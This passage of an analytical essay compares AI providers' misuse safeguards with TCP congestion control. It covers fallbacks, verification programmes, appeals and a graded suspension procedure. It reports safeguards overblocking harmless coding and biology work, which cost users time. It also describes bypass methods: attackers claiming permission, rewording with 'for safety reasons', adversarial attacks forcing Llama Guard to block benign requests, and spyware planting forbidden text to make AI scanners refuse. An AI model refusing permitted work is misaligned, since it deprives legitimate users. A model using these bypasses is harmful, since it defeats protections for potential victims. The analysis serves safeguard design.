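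Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions automatically, and the program recorded the switch in a separate log entry. An evaluator who didn't check the log would credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

Anthropic tested some configurations side by side, which gives a better idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. The table gives scores in per cent. SWE-bench tests repairs to real software, OSWorld tests use of a desktop computer, and Terminal-Bench tests work through typed commands. ProgramBench tests whether a model can rebuild a program from its finished form and its documentation.

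| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5, with fallback | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| ProgramBench | 84–93 | not reported | 79–88 |

On the software repair and desktop tests, the safeguards made almost no difference. These results predate the July classifier, so they don't show how much the classifier affected ordinary coding.

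On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials set off a safeguard and continued with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 1.6 points above Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 scored 5.3 points above it, so the safeguards seem to have removed about 70% of the newer model's advantage. Some of the gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could be chance, since Anthropic ran only 445 trials with Mythos 5. Without a fallback, the trials that set off a safeguard would have ended in a refusal, so Fable 5 could have scored at most 79.1%, which is below Opus 4.8's score.

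Anthropic didn't report a ProgramBench score for Fable 5 because its cybersecurity classifiers block the benchmark's central task. If blocks counted as failures, Fable 5 would score close to zero on a task where its underlying model scores at least 84%.

Independent evaluators handled the problem in different ways. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a combination of tests, included the answers that Opus 4.8 gave on about 8% of tasks. Fable 5 still ranked first.

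Agents' Last Exam, which sets AI agents long tasks, reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that a safeguard had diverted to Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 can't have found the diverted tasks much harder than the others, because it passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 completed itself and 24.0% of all tasks. The switch to a weaker model is therefore a likely reason for the lower pass rate.

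ARC Prize, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, didn't produce a verified score for Fable 5. Anthropic required every user of the model to let it keep their data for 30 days, and ARC Prize wouldn't share its secret questions on those terms. Anthropic keeps the data partly to identify and reduce false positives.

A download speed test can mislead in the same way, because random loss can hold TCP far below the capacity of an idle link.

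### Which harms are documented

The harm shown in the benchmark results is the best documented, because the benchmarks compare the same model with and without its safeguards. The evidence for interrupted work is Anthropic's acknowledgement that Fable 5 stopped harmless requests, and many users' reports about Opus 4.7 and Codex. These sources establish that people lost time or got a weaker model, but not how much time they lost or how many people were affected.

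False alarms plausibly make software less secure, too. The blocked one-line repair that techtipsy described left a flaw open for longer, but techtipsy doesn't report that anyone exploited it. A break-in caused by a blocked repair would be far more serious, but none of these cases includes one.

Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that Fable 5 would turn away people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Its safeguards diverted most biology questions, so they must have affected some medical researchers. But those researchers could still use Opus 4.8, and Neyshabur didn't identify in his posts any project that the safeguards had delayed.

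False alarms may also teach people to get around safeguards. thezvi quotes a researcher who wrote that Fable 5 worked as long as they kept adding "for safety reasons" and never used the word "improve". thezvi suspected that such posts were mostly jokes, but Vaughan seriously advises Codex users to begin security requests by explaining their defensive purpose. Such an explanation could help a classifier if it is honest, but attackers can give the same one.

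The benefits are also hard to document. Anthropic's tests indicate that Fable 5's safeguards work well against attacks. In one test, an outside partner found that the model complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner used 30 publicly known bypass techniques. This is good evidence that the safeguards can stop an attacker, but it doesn't show how many real attacks they stopped, or how many of those would have succeeded with a narrower safety margin. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the deliberate overblocking prevented more harm than it caused.

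## Where AI safeguards differ from TCP

Engineers have dealt with misread packet losses partly by letting senders react less to them. Making AI safeguards more lenient is riskier, because some users lie about what they are doing and some mistakes can't be undone. The two systems also differ in what can be learned from a mistake, who bears the consequences, and how much the right response depends on the cause.

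### Attackers can pose as legitimate users

Radio interference stays the same if a TCP sender stops halving its window after random losses, but people react to a safeguard's rules. If a safeguard lets a request through whenever the user claims to have permission, attackers will claim it too.

Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analyses prompt logs that the security group Cisco Talos collected from attackers' own computers. Most of these attackers simply said they were allowed to do the work, and the model complied. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025, the attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive testing. They also split the attack into small tasks that seemed innocent on their own.

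In the invented example used earlier, the monitor flagged 3,000 security professionals and 90 misusers, so 2.9% of the people flagged were misusers. Suppose 90% of the professionals say they have permission, but only 10% of the misusers do. Then 2,700 professionals and 9 misusers make the claim, and only 0.3% of the people making it are misusers. Once every misuser learns to make the claim, that share rises to 3.2%, slightly higher than among everyone flagged, and the claim is no longer evidence that someone is a professional.

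An identity check is harder to pass than a simple question, but attackers can get around it too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Suspending the key's owner would have punished a victim. One attacker in the same report claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. If that is true, the attacker could have shown a provider real evidence of legitimate security work.

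The best argument for leniency is that strict rules mostly burden the people who obey them. One attacker Biasini describes switched from a model that refused a task to an uncensored one that did it. However, attackers who switch may have to use a weaker model. Only one of the misuse cases Anthropic published for December 2025 to August 2026 involved its heavily safeguarded Fable and Mythos models, and that was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Strict safeguards may have kept attackers away, but Fable 5 was available for only about two of those nine months, and Anthropic could publish only the cases it had detected.

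TCP has to deal with dishonest participants as well. *Low-Rate TCP-Targeted Denial of Service Attacks* (Kuzmanovic and Knightly, 2003) points out that TCP's congestion control assumes computers will cooperate. A selfish sender can ignore every loss and take capacity from others. It can do this without disguising congestion as interference, so a gentler rule for honest senders gives it little additional advantage. Explicit loss notification would be an exception, since a dishonest receiver could report congestion losses as radio losses to get its data faster.

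### A missed attack can be irreversible

A TCP sender keeps a copy of each packet until the receiver acknowledges it, so if it mistakes congestion for random loss, it can still resend the packets that the full queue dropped. Some harm is permanent, such as a lost moment in a video call, and the congestion collapse of 1986 shows how severe the combined effect of such mistakes can be. But the network works again once senders slow down.

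Stolen data can't be taken back. In one case in Anthropic's report, criminals using Claude took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press for a ransom. At another company, only hours passed between the first access and the bulk theft, so a human reviewer who looked at the alarm the next morning would have been too late.

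A harmful request that a safeguard misses doesn't always add much harm. Attackers may have other tools that can do the same job, in which case the AI's help only saves them time or money. Blocking the request may therefore prevent much less harm than the whole attack causes. But saving attackers time can still do a lot of harm if it lets them attack many more victims.

### How common AI-assisted attacks are

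On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerns software that runs AI agents through the steps of an attack. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, security teams originally built such software to test their own defences. Attackers now combine it with cheap open models or with commercial models they access through illegal resellers. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents.

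Because of its timing, this adds to earlier warnings. Three weeks before, the NCSC's chief had warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents, but experts had not yet seen attacks increase to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also described attackers moving from basic prompting to teams of autonomous agents.

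*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, shows a longer trend.

| Year | Reported attacks using AI | Attacks that AI ran at least partly on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

These are counts of published reports, so some of the growth may come from greater attention to the subject. The database lists AI use as confirmed in about half of its 289 cases since 2023.

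Together, these sources are good evidence that real misuse is common enough that a provider can't dismiss its alarms as noise. They don't give the base rate for any particular service. Attackers who buy from an illegal reseller may send requests to OpenAI or Anthropic, but those who run an open model never do, and Martin gives no figures for how many attackers do each.

The NCSC's findings also strengthen the case against false alarms. The agency says the attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses, that their tools give them no new capability, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. If so, a safeguard that stops an engineer from repairing a known flaw may leave open the kind of weakness these attackers look for.

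### Providers seldom learn whether they were right

A TCP sender gets feedback within about one round trip on whether its data arrived. The feedback may never show why a packet was lost, but the sender can test whether a higher rate delivers more data. A failed test usually loses a few packets.

A provider that blocks a request can't observe what the user would have done with the answer. Both attackers and honest users respond to blocks by rewording the request, trying another service or giving up. The provider could test its judgement by answering anyway, but then it might help with an attack.

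Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Past decisions can hide the true outcome in some cases, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. For example, a court that jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows why this makes error rates hard to estimate. The cases with known outcomes aren't a random sample, and analysts can't fully correct for that if the decisions depended on something missing from the data.

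The court will probably hear about it if a released defendant is arrested again, but an AI provider may never find out if an attacker uses its answer on someone else's computer. The provider therefore lacks reliable outcomes for many of the requests it allowed, as well as for those it blocked.

Appeals provide some feedback. The table compares the figures in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) with Anthropic's figures for the previous six months.

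| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

If every wrongly banned user in the first half of 2026 had appealed and won, about 0.4% of the bans would have been mistakes. If the users who didn't appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, the share would be 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. The true share could fall outside this range, because reviewers make mistakes too.

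It's also unclear why appeals succeeded three times as often in 2026. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. The figures include bans for breaking other rules, such as using Claude from an unsupported country, so they don't measure any misuse monitor's error rate.

Human judgement can partly make up for missing outcomes. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' decisions in their place where the experts consistently agree. This could work well for a blocked request to write "Hello, world!", which any programmer would recognise as harmless, but it would work badly for a request to help with a penetration test. The conversation may not show whether the system's owner gave permission, so reviewers could all agree and still be wrong.

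### Who pays for a mistaken slowdown

When a TCP sender slows down, its own transfer takes longer, but everyone sharing the path benefits, and the sender benefits in turn when others slow down. When an AI safeguard throttles someone by mistake, it restricts a user who didn't choose the rule, while much of the rule's protection goes to possible victims elsewhere.

This contrast is easy to exaggerate. A person downloading a file didn't choose Reno or CUBIC either, and a sender that reacts too little to packet loss can slow other people's connections, as BBRv1 did. AI users also benefit from safeguards, which can help protect their own data from theft. Providers, too, lose money if frustrated customers leave.

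AI safeguards differ more clearly from TCP in the burden they place on people they wrongly stop. A TCP user with a bad wireless link does not have to do anything, and the connection speeds up by itself when the link improves. A security professional stopped by a safeguard has to prove that the work is legitimate, and the next job may require the same kind of suspicious-looking request.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out what that proof involved in October 2026. For malware analysis and similar defensive work, Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two days. Individuals needed a government photo ID and might have to take a live selfie. For penetration testing and writing exploits, the target was two weeks, but high demand was making reviews take longer. Only organisations could apply for this second level. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation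 or similar proof needed, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two testers with security certificates. A new firm or a lone tester could fail these conditions without having done anything wrong. Approved users might still find some permitted work blocked.

Providers demand certificates and business records because these are much harder for an attacker to produce than a claim to have permission. Making the process easier for honest applicants might also make deception easier.

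### When withholding help is right whatever the intent

Cutting the congestion window is useful only if congestion caused the packet loss, but withholding an AI model's answer can be right even if the user is honest. For example, working ransomware written for an honest researcher could leak and do the same damage as if an attacker had asked for it.

Anthropic applies this reasoning to the most dangerous requests. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, which predates the October rules, lists ransomware and mass data theft among the uses that customers couldn't unlock by applying for verification. Under the October rules, even verified users may not use Claude for extortion or the mass destruction of data. A researcher blocked under such a rule may lose useful work, but Anthropic hasn't misread their intent, because the decision didn't depend on it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* likewise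 states that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

Only some blocks have this justification. For penetration testing, the user's identity and permission matter, which is why Anthropic verifies people. But most of the documented complaints concern ordinary programming, which providers want to allow. A classifier that flags a text-format repair as an attack has made an ordinary error, even if the rule against attacks is sound.

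TCP should resend a missing packet whatever caused the loss, and it can do so without slowing down. An AI service, however, can't withhold an answer without making the service worse for the user.

### Triggering a slowdown on purpose

TCP and AI safeguards do share one weakness. Someone can deliberately trigger the automatic response to harm another person.

Kuzmanovic and Knightly demonstrated this with TCP's retransmission timeout. Their attacker sent short bursts of traffic that filled a queue on the victim's path, causing enough packet loss to trigger a timeout. When the victim's sender retransmitted, another burst caused another timeout. The attacker was silent most of the time, so its average rate was low. In a test between two Swiss cities, an attack averaging 909 kilobits per second cut the victim's throughput from 9.8 to 1.2 megabits per second.

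The victim's sender correctly detected that a queue had overflowed, so a better way of telling congestion from random loss wouldn't have solved the problem. Slowing down didn't help because the attacker kept sending bursts. In simulations, a router mechanism meant to catch senders that use too much capacity failed to stop the attack, and varying the length of the timeout only weakened the attack. Kuzmanovic and Knightly rejected removing timeouts altogether because senders need them during heavy congestion.

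The same weakness can affect internet routing as well as individual downloads. Routers use the Border Gateway Protocol, which runs over TCP, to exchange information about available paths through the internet. Zhang showed in testbed experiments that low-rate attacks could disrupt these connections (*Low Rate TCP Targeted DoS Attack Disrupts Internet Routing*).

In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) studied attacks that make AI safeguards flag other people's harmless requests. In one test, they made Llama Guard 3, an openly available safety classifier, block more than 97% of harmless requests. The attacker in this test knew the classifier's internal parameters and could alter what the victim's software sent. An attacker would usually know less about a commercial provider's private classifier.

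Criminals and spies have also tried to trigger false alarms in real attacks to hide malicious software. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes spyware containing text about nuclear and biological weapons, apparently meant to make an AI scanner refuse to examine the rest of the file. Conventional detection methods still worked. In September 2026, the security company ESET reported a similar attempt by a Russia-aligned group against a target in Ukraine. In such cases, the safeguard's false alarm could cause a missed attack by stopping the defender's tool from finding the malicious code.

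If a company gives OpenAI no separate identifiers for its users, a hostile user could get everyone's access suspended just by sending suspicious requests. The rules make this possible, though none of the documented cases involved it.

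## Ways to respond before the cause is known

Each of TCP's four remedies for misread losses has a counterpart in AI safeguards: repairing the loss locally, reporting its cause, inferring the cause from other evidence, and undoing a slowdown later. An AI provider can also ask a person to decide, which a TCP sender has no time to do.

### Blocking one action and letting the work continue

The Snoop agent resends a lost packet from the base station, so the distant sender need not slow down. The closest AI counterpart is a denial that covers a single action, as in Codex's Auto-review. The AI agent receives a reason for the denial and continues with the rest of the task. In OpenAI's illustration, the agent found a safer route after most of the denials.

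A denial is a less complete fix than Snoop, which delivers the missing packet, because the denied action stays undone. That matters little if the agent was trying to delete a folder and can move it instead. In a penetration test, there may be no safer way to get the same result, and if there isn't, a series of small denials amounts to refusing the whole job.

OpenAI recommends a similar method to customers who build their own security agents. The customer's software should compare each proposed action with the approved scope of the job, deny unauthorised actions, and pause ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves them. The customer can do this better than OpenAI because it knows which systems it has permission to test. Snoop has a similar advantage because the base station can detect where a packet disappeared. OpenAI also advises denying actions whenever the review is unavailable.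 This is safer, but a fault in the reviewing software then stops harmless work.

### Verifying who the user is

Explicit loss notification reports that the radio link lost a particular packet. Under a verified-access programme, an AI provider checks a person or organisation in advance and relaxes some safeguards for them. This check gives less specific information, because the provider knows who is asking but not why they sent a particular request.

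Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers in 2025, after staff checked each organisation's legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies and information security. The current programmes have several levels. OpenAI launched its cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, in May 2026 and added the Blue and Red levels on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

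| Level | Who can apply | What approval is for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work such as malware analysis, with fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing and writing exploits, with specialised cybersecurity models and fewer refusals on the newest general models |
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis and similar defensive work |
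| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations | Penetration testing and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations that Anthropic reviews in depth with the US government | The highest level of access |

Approved users can still run into safeguards. Daybreak is off by default in Codex, so they get the standard safeguards until they switch it on. Blue leaves those safeguards in place on newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so an individual has to choose between the newest model and fewer refusals. OpenAI warns that some safeguards can apply even with Red.

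Biology programmes focus on institutions. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts only select institutions with OpenAI service agreements. OpenAI acknowledges there that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology.

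#### What verification proves

An identity check can confirm that an applicant is a real person who works for a real company, but not that the owner of a particular server has agreed to a test. OpenAI therefore leaves verified users responsible for staying within their authorisation.

Verification is still useful because it changes the base rate. In the invented example with a million users, an alarm meant a 1.8% chance of misuse. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 professionals and five of the 100 misusers obtain verification. Among verified users, the chance of misuse after an alarm falls to about 0.2%. Among everyone else it rises to 3.2%, because most of the professionals who caused false alarms are no longer in that group. The 2,000 professionals without verification now look more suspicious, although their behaviour hasn't changed.

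Some real professionals are also a risk. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). Anthropic blocked the scientists, according to CBS News (*Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). Checking their profession would not have identified the problem, so a provider has to keep monitoring verified users.

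#### Delay, privacy and exclusion

Anthropic aims to decide on defensive applications within two days, but another of its help pages gives seven business days for any application. Even two days is a long wait for a company under attack, so defenders need to apply before an emergency.

Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data to look for misuse, and by default a person may review requests that its systems flag. That is a serious drawback for a security team working on undisclosed flaws. Customers who already have an exemption from data retention for its Fable or Mythos models can keep it for now. Anthropic plans to offer an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the data in cloud systems the customer controls. Anthropic expects this to give customers the same privacy as if it retained nothing.

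Both companies exclude people for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Daybreak isn't available in every region. Anthropic considers whether someone could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An applicant who fails OpenAI's individual check may be allowed to try again. But OpenAI says its support staff can't overturn the decision or give details of the checks behind it, so a wrongly rejected applicant may never learn what to correct.

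Some of the requirements protect against stolen accounts. Individuals in Daybreak need a physical security key, a small device used for signing in. Anthropic is phasing out ordinary API keys at its Defense level by 15 December 2026, and until then each key expires after seven days. Under that rule, the criminals who used a company's stolen key for about three weeks would have lost access within a week, unless they could also steal its replacement.

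### Reviewing alarms with more context

A TCP sender has little information for inferring why a packet was lost, and delay often turned out to be a poor clue. An AI provider can examine the whole conversation, the files involved and earlier requests, but it still faces a trade-off between blocking legitimate actions and allowing ones it should block. The second-stage review in Anthropic's Claude Code prevented most mistaken blocks but also let more overeager actions through.

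A provider can also retrain the classifier that raises the alarms. Anthropic did this for Fable 5's biology safeguards and announced the result on 7 August 2026. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe benign uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the rules. This update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

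Most of the benefit goes to people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork, and to health professionals doing clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A better classifier can recognise that a question about a blood test is harmless, but if a vaccine researcher and an attacker both ask how to grow the same virus, it can't tell them apart without information about who they are. Retraining the classifier therefore doesn't replace verifying users.

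Anthropic said much less about missed harmful requests. It checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but gave no recall figure for either classifier. The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Suppose the old classifier caused 10,000 biology fallbacks a day, ten of them for harmful requests. If the new one lets through 8,500 of the harmless requests and none of the harmful ones, fallbacks fall by 85%. If it also lets through five of the harmful requests, they fall by 85.05%. The classifier could therefore have lost half its recall without visibly changing the published figure. Nothing suggests that this happened, but only a recall test on the same harmful cases before and after the update could rule it out.

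### Undoing a mistaken response

The Eifel algorithm restores a TCP sender's old window once a timestamp shows that the original packet arrived. An AI provider rarely gets such clear proof of a mistake, so it usually reverses a safeguard's response only if the user notices and objects.

A visible notice is therefore essential. When Codex began displaying messages about fallbacks to GPT-5.2, OpenAI also asked users to report mistakes with a feedback command. A command like that would not have helped with Fable 5's original limits, because users could not see them.

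Responses that expire can end without an appeal. OpenAI's suspension of API access appears to last seven days, after which a wrongly suspended customer should regain access without proving anything. BBRv3 similarly discards its short-term limit and tests the path again. However, attackers also regain access, and a week is a long interruption for a business that depends on the service. Expiry also helps professionals less if new alarms extend the response, as happened with OpenAI's extra checks for GPT-5.6.

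Appeals leave more of the work to the user. Under Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the owner of a banned account has to log in and fill out a form, and the company's Safeguards team can then investigate. Individual subscribers can still export their data.

Anthropic's published figures show that reversals of account bans have become more common. In the second half of 2024, it banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The share of appeals that succeeded was 4.2% in that period, 3.3% a year later and 10.6% in the first half of 2026. From the first of these periods to the last, bans rose about tenfold and overturned bans 28-fold. Few banned users appealed in any of these periods, so most bans were never reviewed on appeal.

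The figures in Anthropic's latest report omit how long successful appeals took and why the original bans were wrong. They also exclude fallbacks and single blocked requests, which affect users who never lose their accounts. No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost access, wants every appeal to bring a real review, a real reason and a way back. An overturned ban gives the user a way back, but the published totals don't show whether Anthropic meets the other two demands.

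A company that admits a mistake doesn't always restore access either. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue from the affected individual accounts. It apologised, but asked those users to reapply under the current rules and didn't guarantee approval.

### Leaving uncertain cases to a person

A safeguard can act on an alarm, ignore it, or defer the case to a person. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) study deferral for intensive care monitors that warn of ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal. In their collection of 5,037 recorded alarms from three US hospitals, 71% were false.

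Their program estimates the probability that an alarm is genuine. It suppresses the alarm if the probability is low, keeps it if the probability is high, and otherwise marks it for review. The main test used 482 alarms, of which 137 were genuine. Averaged over three separately trained versions, the program suppressed 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the genuine ones. The worst version suppressed three genuine alarms.

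The program also comes with a statistical guarantee, at 95% confidence, that no more than 5% of the alarms it suppresses are genuine. Syed and Yasaei tried 59 possible cut-offs on 1,661 other alarms that experts had labelled. For each cut-off, they calculated a plausible upper limit for the share of genuine alarms among the suppressed ones, and accepted the cut-off only if that limit was at most 5%. Trying many cut-offs makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so they made the test stricter.

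That confidence depends on several assumptions:

- Each alarm must be an independent draw from the same population as future alarms. The recordings contained 2.2 alarms on average, and alarms from one recording share a patient and a device, so this isn't exactly true.
- The guarantee is an average and can fail for a particular group. In a related set of tests, 16 of the 213 suppressed alarms (7.5%) were genuine when the monitor had no usable pulse signal.
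- The work used old recordings. Nobody has validated the program for bedside use, and the study didn't measure how well people would judge the deferred cases.

The guarantee also does not directly limit the share of genuine alarms that the program silences, which is what a patient would care about most. When Syed and Yasaei relaxed the guarantee's limit from 5% to 10% in their larger set of tests, silenced genuine alarms rose from 105 to 690 out of 4,323, or from 2.4% to 16%.

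This difference matters even more for AI safeguards, where genuine alarms may be much rarer. In the invented example, only 1.8% of flagged users were misusers, so a provider could dismiss every alarm and still meet a 5% limit on misuse among dismissed alarms. It would need a limit on the share of all misuse that it dismisses, or a far stricter version of the hospital rule. To show with 95% confidence that misuse makes up less than 0.1% of dismissed alarms, it would have to check about 3,000 of them and find no misuse. Its reviewers would also need to label those cases correctly, which is harder than reading a heart trace because the conversation may not reveal the user's intent. Unlike heart patients, attackers would also change their behaviour to resemble the dismissed cases.

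Even so, triage could make human review practical. If a program matched the hospital rates on the invented example's 5,070 alarms, it would dismiss about 3,700, including one or two cases of misuse. At five minutes each, people could review the remaining 1,340 or so in about 112 hours instead of 420. About 6.6% of those cases would be misuse, so reviewers would still find mostly harmless users and might start approving cases out of habit, as the paid testers in Anthropic's study apparently did.

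### One flagged account, from a block to a suspension

A graded procedure combines these methods by requiring more evidence for each stronger response. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for a program that copies saved passwords from a web browser, and a monitor raises an alarm. The user might be a thief, a security tester or someone moving their own passwords to a new computer.

The table starts with everyone in the invented example who received one alarm. Each later stage includes only those whose cases produced the additional evidence.

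| Evidence so far | Misusers | Harmless users | Chance of misuse | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 90 | 4,980 | 1.8% | Block the request, give the reason and leave everything else available |
| An automated review of the whole conversation also finds the request dangerous | 81 | 498 | 14% | Keep the block and invite the user to explain the work or apply for verified access |
| A new conversation produces another alarm with a different trigger | 49 | 50 | 49% | Withhold help with this type of work for a week and ask a person to review the account |
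| The reviewer finds a specific target and evidence that the user has no permission | 39 | 1 | 97.5% | Suspend the user and explain how to appeal |

These numbers are based on three assumptions. First, the automated review confirms 90% of misuse and 10% of false alarms. Second, 60% of the remaining misusers and 10% of the remaining harmless users trigger a second alarm. Third, the reviewer finds the decisive evidence for 80% of these misusers and 2% of these harmless users.

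At the second stage, the provider should check whether the user typed the suspicious text or the assistant read it in a file. If instructions to steal passwords came from a web page, the user may be a victim. The second alarm has to come from a new conversation, because the text that triggered the first could keep triggering alarms in the original one. In this example, the user now asks how to send the copied passwords to an outside server without alerting antivirus software. The reviewer then searches the user's files and finds a fake login page and a list of another company's employees.

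Suspending an account for a week after one flag stopped about 450 additional harmless requests for each additional harmful one. By the third stage, that ratio falls to about seven if the remaining harmless users are all professionals, and after the human review it falls to about 0.2. A suspension that was hard to justify at the start is then reasonable even if the harm it prevents is fairly modest.

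The table's figures hold only if each check makes different mistakes from the previous one. If the automated review confirmed every alarm, the chance of misuse at the final stage would be 81%, so about one in five suspended users would be harmless. The procedure also fails to suspend 51 of the 90 misusers. The service still blocks their flagged requests, but they can keep trying.

For this reason, a provider shouldn't always wait for the full sequence. If an agent appears to be copying a company's data, the provider should pause the account immediately, have a person review it within hours, and restore access if the reviewer finds no misuse. A pause also protects the owner if someone has stolen the account. Before making a suspension permanent, the provider should contact the owner through a separate channel to rule out theft and let them show that they had permission. The provider should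 suspend a whole organisation only if there is evidence that the organisation itself is involved, or if there is no other way to stop the user.

### What a provider should record

To find out which mistakes its safeguards make, a provider needs more than a count of alarms. For each alarm, it should record:

- the monitor's version, score and threshold, and whether it returned a verdict at all or timed out
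- the text or action that triggered the alarm, and whether it came from the user, a file, a web page or the agent
- whether the request fell within the deliberate safety margin
- any earlier alarms with the same trigger
- the response, when it began and ended, and which model answered
- the user's verified status and any permission they had shown for the work
- the most likely cause after review, who decided it, what evidence they used and how certain they were
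- any appeal, its outcome and the time until access returned

With these records, the provider could report separate error rates for software faults, classifier errors, stolen accounts and the other causes. It should keep "unknown" as a possible cause, because forcing reviewers to name a cause would make the figures look more certain than they are. The records would contain sensitive conversations, so the provider should restrict access to them and delete the text after the review and any appeal.

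Alarms and appeals alone would still give a biased sample, so the provider should also review a random selection of requests that it allowed and bans that nobody appealed. Anthropic's appeal figures are consistent with a wide range of error rates, and this review would narrow it. If reviewers checked 1,000 randomly chosen bans and found 50 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a margin of sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points. Reviewers' mistakes would add to the uncertainty, so two people should judge some cases independently.
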